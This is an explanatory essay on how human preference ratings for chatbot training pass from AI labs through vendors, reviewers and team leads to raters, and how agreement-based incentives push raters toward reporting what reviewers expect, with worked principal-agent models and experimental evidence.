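# How rating work passes from AI labs through vendors to individual raters, and where it is distorted

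## From AI lab to rater: who does what and who sees what

AI labs, the companies that develop chatbots (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the best known), pay for people to rate their chatbots' answers. They use the ratings to train a model toward some kinds of answer and away from others, and to test whether a new model does better than the old one. Most raters have no contract with the lab. The lab buys ratings from a vendor, an outside company that recruits raters, pays them and checks their work. At the vendor, reviewers check the ratings and can approve, change or reject them, while team leads pass on instructions and monitor a group's speed and quality scores.

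A label is the recorded verdict on one item, such as "answer A is better". Several people who are accountable to one another shape each label before a lab trains on it, and each of them sees only part of the process. This makes it hard to say whose view the label records.

### How ratings enter a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a model that has learned to predict text by training on a vast amount of it. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer by the campaign group Privacy International, describes two later stages that use human judgment. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples that people have written or labeled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank the model's answers and the model learns from the rankings.

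The basic task in RLHF is the preference comparison, in which a rater sees a question with two answers and says which is better. Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for a course on RLHF, that raters compare answers because judging two answers takes less skill than writing a good one. Labs rely on comparisons mostly where no answer key exists, such as for deciding which of two poems is better, which a program can't settle the way it can check a sum.

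The form that raters fill in affects the result. Some forms offer five grades with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on Claude used eight grades and no tie, so a rater who saw no difference still had to choose one answer. Before training, almost every lab reduces the grades to one chosen and one rejected answer. This removes most of the detail, so the training data doesn't distinguish a hesitant choice from a certain one.

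A second model, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give any answer a score. The usual method goes back to a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If the two scores are equal, A has an even chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The lab then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Raters influence the chatbot only through this scoring model, which receives their labels but no information about how they were produced.

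Even honest labels fit the formula badly. It assumes that each answer has one fixed score, but Lambert points out that people's preferences shift over time and with the wording of the question. A single number also has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone and length. The rater's culture and the design of the form also affect that number.

For specialist work, labs also buy rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give an answer ten points for telling the user to call an ambulance and subtract five for suggesting they wait until morning. A grading model can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers, far more than the doctor could grade, but it also applies any mistake or borrowed opinion the rubric contains.

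Labs use some ratings to test models rather than train them. Raters compare a new model with its predecessor or a rival, and the lab uses the results to decide what to release. This testing has become a business: Arena, which began as a public website where visitors compared chatbots, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within some eight months of starting to sell such tests to companies, according to Lambert. A bad label in a test distorts the lab's estimate of how good the model is, rather than making the model slightly worse as a bad training label would. If the same vendor supplies both training and test ratings under the same instructions, both sets can contain the same errors, and the model can score well by repeating them.

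### The size of the market and its few large clients

The work used to be mostly simple labeling, such as marking pedestrians in photographs, and much of it still is. Demand for professionals grew during 2026. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, describes platforms that offer $100 an hour or more to people who review AI-written work, evaluate answers or demonstrate how they approach a problem. By contrast, Privacy International cites Kenyan labelers who earn as little as $2 an hour.

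Mercor, a San Francisco vendor that specializes in professionals, shows how fast the expert side has grown. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, and counted more than five million experts in the company's network. The reported figures of 30,000 contractors and $4 million a day are probably a better guide to how much work is under way at one time. The daily figure is of the same order as the revenue in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which The Information based on internal financial documents. It puts gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, or roughly $3.4 million a day, 70% above the total for all of 2025.

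About 91% of that revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general models that chatbots run on. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Foody says other large companies are now buying the same services, so the share may fall.

Vendors listed on stock exchanges report how much of their revenue comes from their largest customers. Appen, an Australian company that claims more than a million contractors, earned 67.9% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from its five largest customers, down from 71.4% a year earlier (Appen, 2026). Innodata, an American data company, earned about 58% of its 2025 revenue from a single customer, up from 48% in 2024, and no other customer accounted for as much as 10%.

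A vendor in this position cannot easily argue with a client about what the client's guidelines ask for. Losing one account can mean losing half the business, and smaller declines hurt too. Revenue in Appen's Global division, which covers everything outside China, Japan and Korea, fell 26.9% in a year, partly because existing projects shrank. Vendors are also under pressure to limit labor costs. Appen spent about 45 cents of every dollar it earned on its crowd of contractors and another 18 on project employees, and it made a loss. Where the client pays a fixed price per item, each extra minute that a rater spends thinking reduces the vendor's margin.

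Labs and vendors depend on each other. Good raters are scarce, and vendors favor clients with large budgets and famous names, according to Lambert, who helped commission human data at the AI company Hugging Face. A small lab may have to accept whatever a vendor offers. Vendors have the most reason to anticipate the wishes of the biggest labs.

### One comparison, from the order to the delivered batch

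In an invented example, a lab wants better answers to medical questions, and a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood pressure medicine. Answer A is three sentences long, says the combination can be risky for some people and tells the user to ask a pharmacist. Answer B is a page long, friendly and well laid out, and says there is nothing to worry about.

The lab starts with a contract and guidelines, the written rules for what counts as a good answer. Lambert puts a typical contract for several batches at around $500,000 and says buyers throw out much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. Outsiders normally don't see the guidelines. OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 but later deleted them, and the copy now online is one Lambert recovered. The lab's staff are paid to improve the model. They know what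 they meant by the guidelines and will see the finished labels, but they don't see the raters' working day, such as how long a rater spent on the ibuprofen question or what a supervisor had said that morning.

The vendor turns the guidelines into a training course, a target for items per hour and a quality score. It earns money when the lab accepts its work. It sees every rater's record and every complaint from the lab, but usually not how the labels affect the model, so its only direct evidence of whether a batch was good is that the lab accepted it.

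Quality scores therefore rest on things the vendor can count. One is the agreement rate, the share of items on which a rater's label matches that of another rater or a reviewer. Another is how often the rater's labels match those fixed in advance for test questions, which the vendor mixes into the ordinary work.

Agreement can matter before a rater has done any paid work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes how OpenAI chose labelers from the freelancing site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. The researchers labeled a set of items themselves and compared applicants' answers with their own. They used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement, both on flagging sensitive text and on ranking answers, and a score of 6 out of 7 for written demonstrations. They then made the final choice by their own judgment. A screen like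 this removes people who cannot follow the task, but it also favors both people who share the researchers' taste and people who are good at guessing it, without distinguishing between them.

Next comes the team lead, who has a group of raters and a dashboard. The vendor judges team leads on their group's speed and quality, so team leads watch both. They hear the raters' questions and the vendor's instructions but rarely the lab's reasons. If a team lead tells the group that "the client likes detailed answers", the raters cannot tell whether the lab wrote that, the vendor inferred it from a rejected batch, or the team lead made it up to stop an argument.

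Raters are paid by the task or by the hour, and only while the vendor keeps them on the project. On many platforms, software does some of the supervision. Privacy International's explainer describes timers that return unfinished tasks to the common pool and systems that use past performance to decide who may claim new work. When the rater opens the ibuprofen item, they see the two answers and the guidelines. They often aren't told who the client is, and sometimes they aren't told the purpose either. The same explainer cites a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found Kenyan workers labeling for projects with code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst" without knowing what they were training a machine to do. A conscientious rater looks up the drugs, finds that B is wrong and picks A. If that takes six minutes and the target is four, checking the answers gets the rater recorded as slow.

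A reviewer then checks the label. Usually the reviewer also has a target to meet, and someone else checks a sample of their decisions. The reviewer sees the verdict and perhaps a sentence of explanation, but not the search that led to the verdict. A reviewer who finds B more helpful can change the label, and the lab will never learn that the rater chose A unless the vendor keeps the label's history and hands it over.

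Finally, the vendor delivers the batch, and the lab inspects a sample before accepting or rejecting the batch. A rejected batch goes back for rework, and the raters hear some version of the reason. Acceptance means that the labels in the sample looked right to whoever examined them. The details vary by vendor, and some labs employ raters directly, but in most arrangements the people who see the work being done are not the people who know what it is for.

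### Principals and agents

Economists call the party who orders work the principal and the party who does it the agent, and they use the terms when the principal cannot fully observe the agent's knowledge or effort. A lab that buys ratings is a principal in this sense, because it pays for raters' judgment but cannot observe their thinking.

Everyone between the lab and the rater acts as both principal and agent. The vendor is the lab's agent and the principal of everyone it pays. A team lead answers to the vendor's managers and gives orders to raters. Reviewers have no staff, but their approval decides whether a rater's work counts, so they stand in for the principal toward raters, while the vendor scores them as agents. Each of them can want to do the job well and still pass on something different from what the lab intended, because each has to satisfy a measure chosen by someone above them,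 who is working to another measure.

The lab can therefore act only against the vendor, by fining it, renegotiating or leaving. It cannot reward the rater who spent six minutes on ibuprofen, because it does not know that this rater exists.

### Carelessness, imposed rules and expected views

A considered judgment is the verdict a rater would reach after reading both answers properly and asking which serves the user better, without thinking about who will check the work. For the ibuprofen item, it is A. If the delivered label is B, that could have happened in three different ways.

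The rater may have been careless because they were tired and behind on the target, and chosen B for its tidy layout without judging the medicine at all. Or the rater may have thought A better but entered B because the instructions required it, with a rule such as "when both answers are on topic, choose the more detailed one". The third possibility is that the rater had no such instruction and thought A better, but remembered that a reviewer had overturned two short answers the week before and entered B to be safe. In that case the rater entered the expected view, meaning what they thought the reviewer or the lab wanted.

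A lab may have good reasons to impose one rule on all raters, and it may have written that rule itself. An imposed rule becomes a problem when the lab believes it is buying raters' own judgment, or when someone lower down invented the rule without the lab's knowledge. Lambert lists as an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and a lab that does not know the answer cannot interpret its data with much confidence.

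The expected view is also hard to tell apart from a rater's considered judgment. Raters learn from corrections, and a rater who has been persuaded by a reviewer now holds a different considered judgment, which is how training should work. From outside, persuasion and compliance look the same. The distinction also applies to reviewers, who can skim, obey a rule or guess at what the client wants just as raters can. The lab receives the reviewers' version.

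These distortions affect the reward model differently. Suppose 80 of 100 careful raters would choose A. If a quarter of all labels come from people clicking at random, A's share drops to 72.5%. A still has a clear majority, and more data will make up for much of the lost signal. If instead half of the raters who prefer A enter B because they expect the reviewer to like it, A's share drops to 40%. The reward model then learns that B is better, and more labels of the same kind only make it more certain. Imposed rules can also reverse the order, as can carelessness that follows a pattern, such as when a hurried rater always picks the longer text.

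They also call for different checks. Test questions catch random clicking fairly well. Imposed rules leave traces in training slides, chat messages and the memories of the people who received them, so a lab could find many of them by asking to see every instruction, including those from team leads. Expected views leave no documents, and raters who enter them can do better on the ordinary checks. If the writer of a test question preferred B, a rater who looked up the drugs fails it. In the example, two careful raters picked at random would agree on the ibuprofen item 68% of the time, but the agreement rate rises to 100% once every rater has learned to enter B.

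## Why raters paid for agreement report what the reviewer expects

Vendors usually reward agreement because they need raters to read both answers carefully but cannot watch them do it. Most preference comparisons have no answer key, so a vendor can only check a rater's label against someone else's. The economist Canice Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that this situation alone can make employees tell supervisors what the supervisors already think, even when the supervisors don't want flattery.

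*Why Yes Men*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model. A boss needs to estimate some quantity. An employee can study the question, and the harder they work, the more accurate their estimate gets. The boss also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn more about the right answer than these two estimates, the boss can reward effort only by paying the employee for coming close to the boss's own number. This works as long as the employee knows nothing about that number, because studying the question is then the only way to get near it. Once the employee can find out what the boss thinks, they put some of their effort into that instead. With several employees, the boss can also pay each of them for coming close to the others, as a vendor does when it scores raters on their agreement rate, but this gives them a reason to learn what their colleagues will answer.

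The pressure to conform therefore comes from the incentives meant to make people work. Prendergast found that this pressure causes losses even when employees don't mind risk, and that it tends to centralize decisions. A firm may even do better without incentive pay, because its employees then stay honest. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, found the same behavior among employees competing for promotion when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterward. Preference comparisons fit the second condition well, because no later event shows whether answer A to one question was better, and the finished chatbot reflects a huge number of labels.

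### Matching the reviewer, in numbers

An invented example shows how far the two goals drift apart. Let t be how much better answer A really is than answer B, so that t is positive when A is better and negative when B is. Across many items t averages zero and has a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The rater's own reading is s and the reviewer's view is r. The rater also has a hint h about the reviewer's view, such as a remark from the team lead or a memory of which labels came back changed:

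$$s = t + e_1, \qquad r = t + e_2, \qquad h = r + e_3$$

The three errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, so the rater and the reviewer are equally good judges. The hint is the reviewer's view plus random error.

A rater who wants to come as close as possible to the truth reports a weighted sum, as + bh. The best weights solve two equations:

$$2a + b = 1, \qquad a + 3b = 1$$

The 2 and the 3 are the variances of s and h, and the other two coefficients on the left are their covariance. The numbers on the right are the covariances of s and h with t. The solution is a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, so the honest report is 0.4s + 0.2h. An honest rater gives the hint some weight because the reviewer's opinion is also evidence.

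A rater whose pay depends on matching the reviewer tries to come close to r instead. This changes only one number in the second equation, which becomes a + 3b = 2, because the hint contains the reviewer's error as well as the truth, and predicting that error now helps the rater match r. The solution is 0.2s + 0.6h, which gives the rater's own reading half as much weight as before and the hint three times as much.

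Take the ibuprofen question again, and suppose the rater's reading favors A (s = 1) while the hint favors B (h = −1). The honest report is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is a label for A. The matching report is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, a label for B. If all the quantities follow bell curves, the two reports lead to different labels on about 16% of items. On the same assumption, the labels compare as follows:

| What the rater reports | Picks the truly better answer | Picks the reviewer's choice |
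|---|---|---|
| Own reading only (s) | 75% | 67% |
| Honest best estimate (0.4s + 0.2h) | 78% | 76% |
| Best guess at the reviewer's view (0.2s + 0.6h) | 74% | 82% |

Copying this reviewer reduces accuracy only modestly on a single item, because the reviewer is a competent judge. But a vendor that ranks raters by agreement with the reviewer puts the least accurate of the three raters at the top.

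The hint also gives raters less reason to read the answers. With neither the hint nor the answers, a rater's estimate of the reviewer's view has an average squared error of 2. Reading the answers cuts that to 1.5. The hint alone cuts it to 0.67, and reading the answers as well cuts it to 0.60. The hint therefore reduces the benefit of reading from 0.5 to about 0.07, a factor of 7.5. Overcoming Bias concludes that a boss in this model should hide their opinion until the last possible moment and keep employees from comparing notes.

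### How the risk of removal changes the choice

Raters usually enter a choice rather than a number, and they can lose more than a bonus. Let V be what a rater loses if the label fails review, in dollars, and H the money value the rater puts on being honest. Let p be the chance that the honest label passes. With only two possible labels, the other one passes exactly when the honest one fails. Honesty pays if

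$$H - (1-p)V \;\ge\; -pV, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{H}{V}\right)$$

If a rater loses only the item's $5 payment when a label fails, and also values honesty at $5, the right-hand side is zero. The rater then gains by labeling honestly, or breaks even if the honest label is certain to fail.

The risk of being removed from a project raises the threshold further. If each failed label carries a 2% risk of losing a project that would bring in another $2,000, the expected loss is $40, so V rises to $45 and the threshold to 0.44. A rater who thinks the honest label has a 40% chance of passing now does better to enter the other one, even though their conscience and their reading of the answers haven't changed.

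In a group, this can reverse the result. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A, but all 100 put the chance that the reviewer prefers A at 0.4. That is below the threshold, so the 60 enter B. The other 40 prefer B anyway and expect it to pass. The lab receives 100 votes for B, although most of the group preferred A. Agreement between two raters picked at random rises from about 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) to 100%, which looks like a perfect batch on a vendor's dashboard. Real raters would not all hold the same belief about the reviewer, but the majority flips if only 11 of the 60 switch.

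The outcome depends heavily on the penalty. If the removal risk is 1% instead of 2%, V is $25 and the threshold is 0.40, so the same 60 raters are only just willing to answer honestly. Prendergast suggests, by the same logic, that a firm might drop incentive pay to protect honesty.

The threshold also depends on H, which can change. Hafalir and Menzies (2022) add a cost of lying to the standard principal-agent model. When that cost is high enough, the principal can offer the contract it would choose if it could see everything. They also suggest a vicious circle, in which people take incentive contracts as a sign that the firm distrusts them, and people who feel distrusted mind lying less. If H falls from $5 to $2 in the example with V at $45, the threshold rises from 0.44 to 0.48. If H is zero, the threshold is 0.5, and the rater enters whichever label is more likely to pass.

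A rater with no real opinion on an item has no view to hide, and a slight hint of what the reviewer expects can settle the label. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often construct preferences on the spot, influenced by wording and context, and that many labels reflect no genuine preference. Models of conformity assume that the rater has a view, so they overstate how much judgment is lost on close calls. The lab's data are still no better, because the label looks like a preference even when the rater had none.

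Penalties do make raters try somewhat harder. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), a study of online piecework, reports better work from people who were unsure what would be accepted than from people with a guaranteed base payment. If a vendor removed every risk, raters might report what the reviewer expects less often but click carelessly more often, though a lab can average out careless answers more easily than answers meant to match the reviewer's.

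### Why more raters do not solve it

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to buy more of them, and it works when raters' errors are independent. If each of n raters has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, then the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

The second term shrinks as n grows, while the first stays where it is. Setting the whole expression equal to σ²/m gives the number m of independent raters who would do as well:

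$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters give about as much information as 10 independent ones. The first 100 raters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, so the next 900 add the equivalent of less than one. Raters who took the same training course, heard the same remark from a team lead or settled their labels in a meeting may well have errors that correlate by more than 0.1.

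Matching has a worse effect than a general correlation because it makes every rater share one person's mistake. Suppose the worked example had a very large crowd of raters, each with their own reading of the answers and their own hint about the same reviewer. Averaging would remove the raters' errors and the noise in the hints, but not the reviewer's error. The matching reports average out to 0.8t + 0.6e₂, where e₂ is the reviewer's error, and the majority picks the better answer about 80% of the time, however large the crowd, compared with 74% for a single matching rater. A crowd that reports its honest best estimates reaches about 90%, and doesn't do better because each member sensibly gives the reviewer's opinion some weight, and those weights add up. The majority approaches 100% only if raters report their own readings and ignore the hints.

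When raters are paid for agreement, the lab also gains little from buying a rating as well as a review of the same item. With the reviewer's view alone, the best estimate of t has an average squared error of 0.50. Adding the rater's honest report lowers the error to 0.36, but adding a report meant to match the reviewer's view lowers it only to 0.48.

### What reviewers and team leads add

The reviewer in these calculations has a sincere view and mostly keeps it private. Overcoming Bias identifies this as the gap in Prendergast's account, because real bosses with yes-men mostly encourage their staff to find out what the boss thinks. One explanation the post offers is that managers have superiors of their own. If those superiors judge a manager partly by whether subordinates agree with the manager, the manager has good reason to tell subordinates in advance which answer to give.

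A team lead whose score includes the group's agreement with reviewers is in that position. Telling the group what reviewers like raises the score immediately. In the worked example, it removes the blur from the hint. If the team lead passes on the reviewer's view exactly, h equals r, so the best-matching report is r and the rater's own reading gets zero weight.

Checking reviewers more closely can recreate the problem one level up. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, a study of supervisors who favor some workers over others, Prendergast and Topel (1993) argue that directly monitoring supervisors' decisions has many problems, including that it creates yes-men. Firms may do better to make pay less sensitive to performance ratings and to hand out rewards by bureaucratic rules, even though such rules are inefficient. In a vendor, a reviewer who expects an audit has to guess what the auditor would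 have said, and the rater has to predict what the reviewer will guess.

People at every level also have several tasks, and their superiors measure only some of them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model a person who divides effort between tasks, where more effort on one makes effort on the others harder. A stronger reward for the task the employer can measure then draws effort away from the task it can't. If the unmeasured task matters enough, a fixed wage can work better than any bonus, because people will do a certain amount of work willingly and will divide it sensibly if no reward favors one task.

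At $1 per item, a rater who takes six minutes to look up the drugs earns $10 an hour, and one who skips the search and takes four minutes earns $15. The careful rater earns a third less, and a team lead scored on items per hour has no reason to object to the faster method. The contract between lab and vendor has the same weakness, because a lab that pays for accepted items rewards the vendor for whatever passes acceptance. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) reviews these "get what you pay for" problems, focusing on supply deals between companies.

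Reviewers and raters can also gain by helping each other. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how productive the agent could have been, and can hide that proof but not invent it. The agent is willing to pay the supervisor to hide it. To prevent this deal, the principal must either pay the supervisor at least as much for reporting as silence is worth to the agent, or reduce what the agent stands to lose from a report.

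In the removal example, a rater would pay up to $45 to get a doubtful label approved. Even without a payment, a rater who never appeals and a reviewer who approves quickly are already doing each other a favor, since both meet their targets and the agreement rate goes up. Heavier penalties make such favors more valuable. A vendor could instead pay reviewers for each error they find. This would be safe if supervisors could not invent evidence, as Tirole assumes, but reviewers of preference comparisons more or less can, because they can call almost any short answer unhelpful. A bounty would encourage them to overturn defensible labels and give raters even more reason to guess what the reviewer expects.

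*Middle Managers and Performance Evaluations* (2023) models a layered firm in which the principal wants the worker to make an effort and the manager to report truthfully on the worker. The principal can tie payments to the team's verifiable output as well as to the manager's opinion. A lab has no comparable measure for one team of raters, because it mixes their labels with many others before it can observe any results.

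The people who send labels and explanations up the chain have interests of their own. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, study messages that cost nothing to send, that the receiver cannot verify, and that must pass through a chain of intermediaries. Everyone in the chain may want to influence what the final receiver does. When nobody randomizes their messages, adding intermediaries cannot improve what the receiver learns, and their order makes no difference. The *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) shows that making one intermediary more biased can shrink the set of outcomes the chain can produce but cannot add to it.

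For ratings, this means a biased team lead can do as much damage as an equally biased executive at the vendor, and honest people elsewhere in the chain cannot undo it. The conclusions fail once people randomize their messages, although Ambrus and colleagues also give a condition under which the conclusions hold for every equilibrium. People in the model also understand one another's biases and can discount for them, whereas a lab can't discount for a team lead's instruction to favor detailed answers if it doesn't know about it.

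*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* describes a related model in which a sender must persuade a series of intermediaries to reach the person who decides. The two natural strategies are to persuade the person immediately above and to persuade whoever in the hierarchy is hardest to persuade. Only the first is practical for raters, because they know their reviewer but usually know nobody at the lab.

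### Bonus contracts and test questions

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) argue that better contracts can remove the conflict between effort and honesty. Their reply to Prendergast, *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, shows that what they call integrity contracts can make a worker both exert effort and report truthfully.

The worked example suggests one way to do this. The vendor asks for s and h separately, calculates 0.2s + 0.6h itself, and pays according to how close the result is to the reviewer's view. The rater gains nothing by misstating either number, because the formula already gives the best guess of that view. The lab still receives s. The bonus has to be 7.5 times as steep as it would be without hints to make reading the answers worth the rater's effort. Real forms would also need a box for what the rater has heard about the reviewer's taste. A rater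 who fears removal is unlikely to fill it in honestly, and a vendor may not want the lab to read it.

Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, apply principal-agent theory to chatbot ratings directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater treats a share η of items with full care and flips a coin on the rest. The company cannot see η, so it checks n labels. Each check succeeds with probability

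$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where c measures how much the check reveals. A coin-flipper, with η = 0, passes half the time under any check.

If an expert labels the same item and the company looks for agreement, then c is the average over items of

$$4\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where q is the chance that a careful rater picks A and qₑ is the chance that the expert does. On the ibuprofen item, with both at 0.8, c is 0.36, so a careful rater passes 68% of the time. If the expert likes detailed answers and picks A only 20% of the time, c becomes −0.36. The careful rater then passes only 32% of such checks and looks worse than someone flipping a coin. Liu and colleagues allow for negative values but think it unlikely that rater and expert would differ on most items. That is reasonable for a general dataset and less so for a project where an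 instruction has pushed all the experts the same way.

Even without that problem, a company learns little from expert checks. On three of the four public datasets that Liu and colleagues studied, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, checking hundreds of them every week would take so much of an expert's time that the expert might as well do the labeling.

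Their alternative is self-consistency, in which raters see some items twice and the company compares the two labels. Here c equals 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that even a careful rater guesses again the second time. With δ at 0.02, a value they use in simulations, a fully careful rater passes 99% of the time. Self-consistency needs far fewer comparisons when opinions are divided. Suppose every item is as divided as the ibuprofen question, and the company wants to tell a rater who is careful on 80% of items from one who is always careful, with a 5% chance of error either way. By a standard approximation, that takes about 1,900 comparisons with an expert but only about 50 repeated items.

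Self-consistency also has an advantage over the agreement rate because it does not reward raters for agreeing with anyone else. But it cannot detect raters who report what the reviewer expects. A rater who always enters what the reviewer likes gives the same label both times and passes every check, as does one who always picks the longer answer. The model leaves out such raters because everyone in it is either careful or random.

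Liu and colleagues then ask how to turn the checks into pay. Their benchmark is a company that can see η directly, and they measure how far real contracts fall short of what that company could achieve. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus if the rater passes enough checks. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share passed. They prove that as n grows, the shortfall shrinks at these rates:

$$\text{binary: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}, \qquad\qquad \text{linear: } \frac{1}{n}$$

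No contract can shrink the shortfall faster than 1/n, where n is the number of checks. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its original size under the linear contract, but only to about 44% under the binary contract.

The binary contract does worse because raters respond to the cutoff. As checks become more precise, a rater can ease off to just above the passing mark, where a little bad luck can still make them lose the bonus. The model's raters dislike uncertain income, so the company has to pay them for that risk. If raters could choose only from a few fixed levels of effort, they couldn't ease off gradually, and an earlier result shows that binary contracts would then close the gap exponentially fast. If raters didn't mind risk, the amount of checking wouldn't matter. A vendor that removes people below a quality score also sets a cutoff, which gives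 raters the same reason to aim just above it.

The companion paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), deals with test questions, which it calls golden questions. It proves that the slow rate for a pass-or-fail bonus holds for a broad class of ways to estimate effort, including ones suited to written answers. It also derives two requirements for a good test question. The answer should be nearly certain, so that a wrong label points to carelessness, and the question should look like ordinary work, so that raters don't save their attention for it.

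To find such items, they pick the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, its choice matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of items where it was most confident. They also ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Some test questions were picked by the reward model, and others were the more common kind, which contain an obvious instruction such as to select the first option. Raters who got every test question right were more accurate on the remaining items than those who missed one. This gap was wider for the questions picked by the reward model, so they are better at finding raters who don't read.

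It is much weaker evidence of judgment on hard items, since the method deliberately leaves out close calls. The test answers also come from opinions, because the reward model learned them from earlier labels. If raters on an earlier project entered B whenever B was longer, the reward model may be highly confident that the long ibuprofen answer is better. The method would then select that item as a test question, with B as the correct answer. Liu and colleagues recommend that human experts filter the list, which removes only the mistakes those experts would not make themselves.

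Both papers model a company that contracts directly with raters and observes their own labels, with no vendor in between. When a lab buys through a vendor, reviewers may have already changed some of the 100 delivered labels it checks, and for those labels the check measures the reviewers' work instead of the raters'. The vendor may also recognize the repeated items or test questions and coach raters on them. It can accept a linear bonus from the lab and still pay raters by a cutoff, removing those who fall below it. The proofs are about the effects of the rater's contract, which a lab that buys through a vendor usually doesn't write.

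### When matching does no harm

So far t, the truth about which answer is better, has been separate from the reviewer's view. The two are sometimes the same, for example when a lab wants every answer to follow a house style or to refuse certain requests under a written policy. If the reviewer's view is the standard, the report 0.2s + 0.6h is better, with an average squared error of 0.6 compared with 1.0 for the honest estimate of t.

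The philosopher Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) offers a way to sort such cases. In the extension model, raters apply the lab's judgment to cases that its staff have no time for. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Test questions written by the designers suit this model. In the evidence model, raters supply information that the designers lack, about facts or about what a community thinks. In the authority model, a representative group of raters has some right to decide how the chatbot behaves, and its decision binds the lab even where the lab disagrees.

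Agreement between raters is a sensible check in the extension model, and in the evidence model when the question is factual. Coyne considers agreement measures inappropriate when the lab wants to know what a population prefers or wants the group to decide, because there is no reason to expect people to agree. The wording of the question should also fit the model. A lab that wants raters to apply its own view can ask "Which best fits company policy?", while a lab that wants the raters' views can ask whether the system should be able to produce an output.

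Even under the extension model, the reviewer is only one reader of the lab's rules. If the reviewer works for a vendor that inferred the rule from a rejected batch, the reviewer's label is again what the lab meant plus an error, and matching the reviewer spreads that error to every rater. Matching is harmless to the extent that the error is small. A lab can estimate the size of the error by having the people who wrote the guidelines label some items without seeing the reviewer's labels, then comparing the two sets.

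Coyne's main recommendation is to split a task into parts and treat each part by the model that fits it. For the ibuprofen question, checking whether an answer follows the lab's formatting rules is a matching task. Judging whether the medical advice is safe requires evidence from people who know about drugs, and their agreement is informative if they reached their answers separately. Asking which of two safe answers people would rather receive is a survey of their preferences. If 60 of 100 people prefer A, two randomly chosen raters in an accurate survey will agree only about 52% of the time, and a vendor that pushes that figure higher makes the survey less accurate.

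## Experiments on whether people report what they think is wanted

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researcher hopes to see. Social scientists call this experimenter demand and have worried about it since at least the 1960s because it could make a false hypothesis look true. A rater who enters the view they think is expected does much the same thing, but with income at stake. Experiments on experimenter demand therefore give some idea of how far people will go to please a requester when they gain little or nothing by it. Studies of online piecework add evidence about people who copy their instructions or are scored on agreement.

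### Hints about what the experimenter wants

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) reports seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. About 16,000 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the rest from a panel that resembled the US population. Each participant did one of eleven standard tasks from behavioral economics, such as the dictator game, in which a person decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else.

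De Quidt and colleagues gave some participants a weak hint, which said that the researchers expected people shown these instructions to give, work or invest more than they normally would. Others read the same sentence with "less" in place of "more". A strong hint told people they would do the researchers a favor by choosing more, or less, than usual. The researchers measured the gap between the "more" and "less" groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's choices vary.

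The weak hints produced an average gap of 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The strong hints produced an average gap of 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. In the dictator game, people gave 17% less after the weak "less" hint than after the weak "more" hint, and 42% less when the hints were strong.

Afterward, participants said what they thought the study was trying to show. The weak and strong hints had shifted these beliefs by similar amounts, so the strong hints probably didn't work by making more people notice what the researchers wanted. The strong hints may have made participants more certain of it, or participants may have responded to being asked for a favor.

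In one experiment, people did the same task twice, first without a hint and then with a strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change their choice and 5% moved the other way. If raters responded like this to a team lead who asked for longer answers, too few would move the other way to cancel out those who complied.

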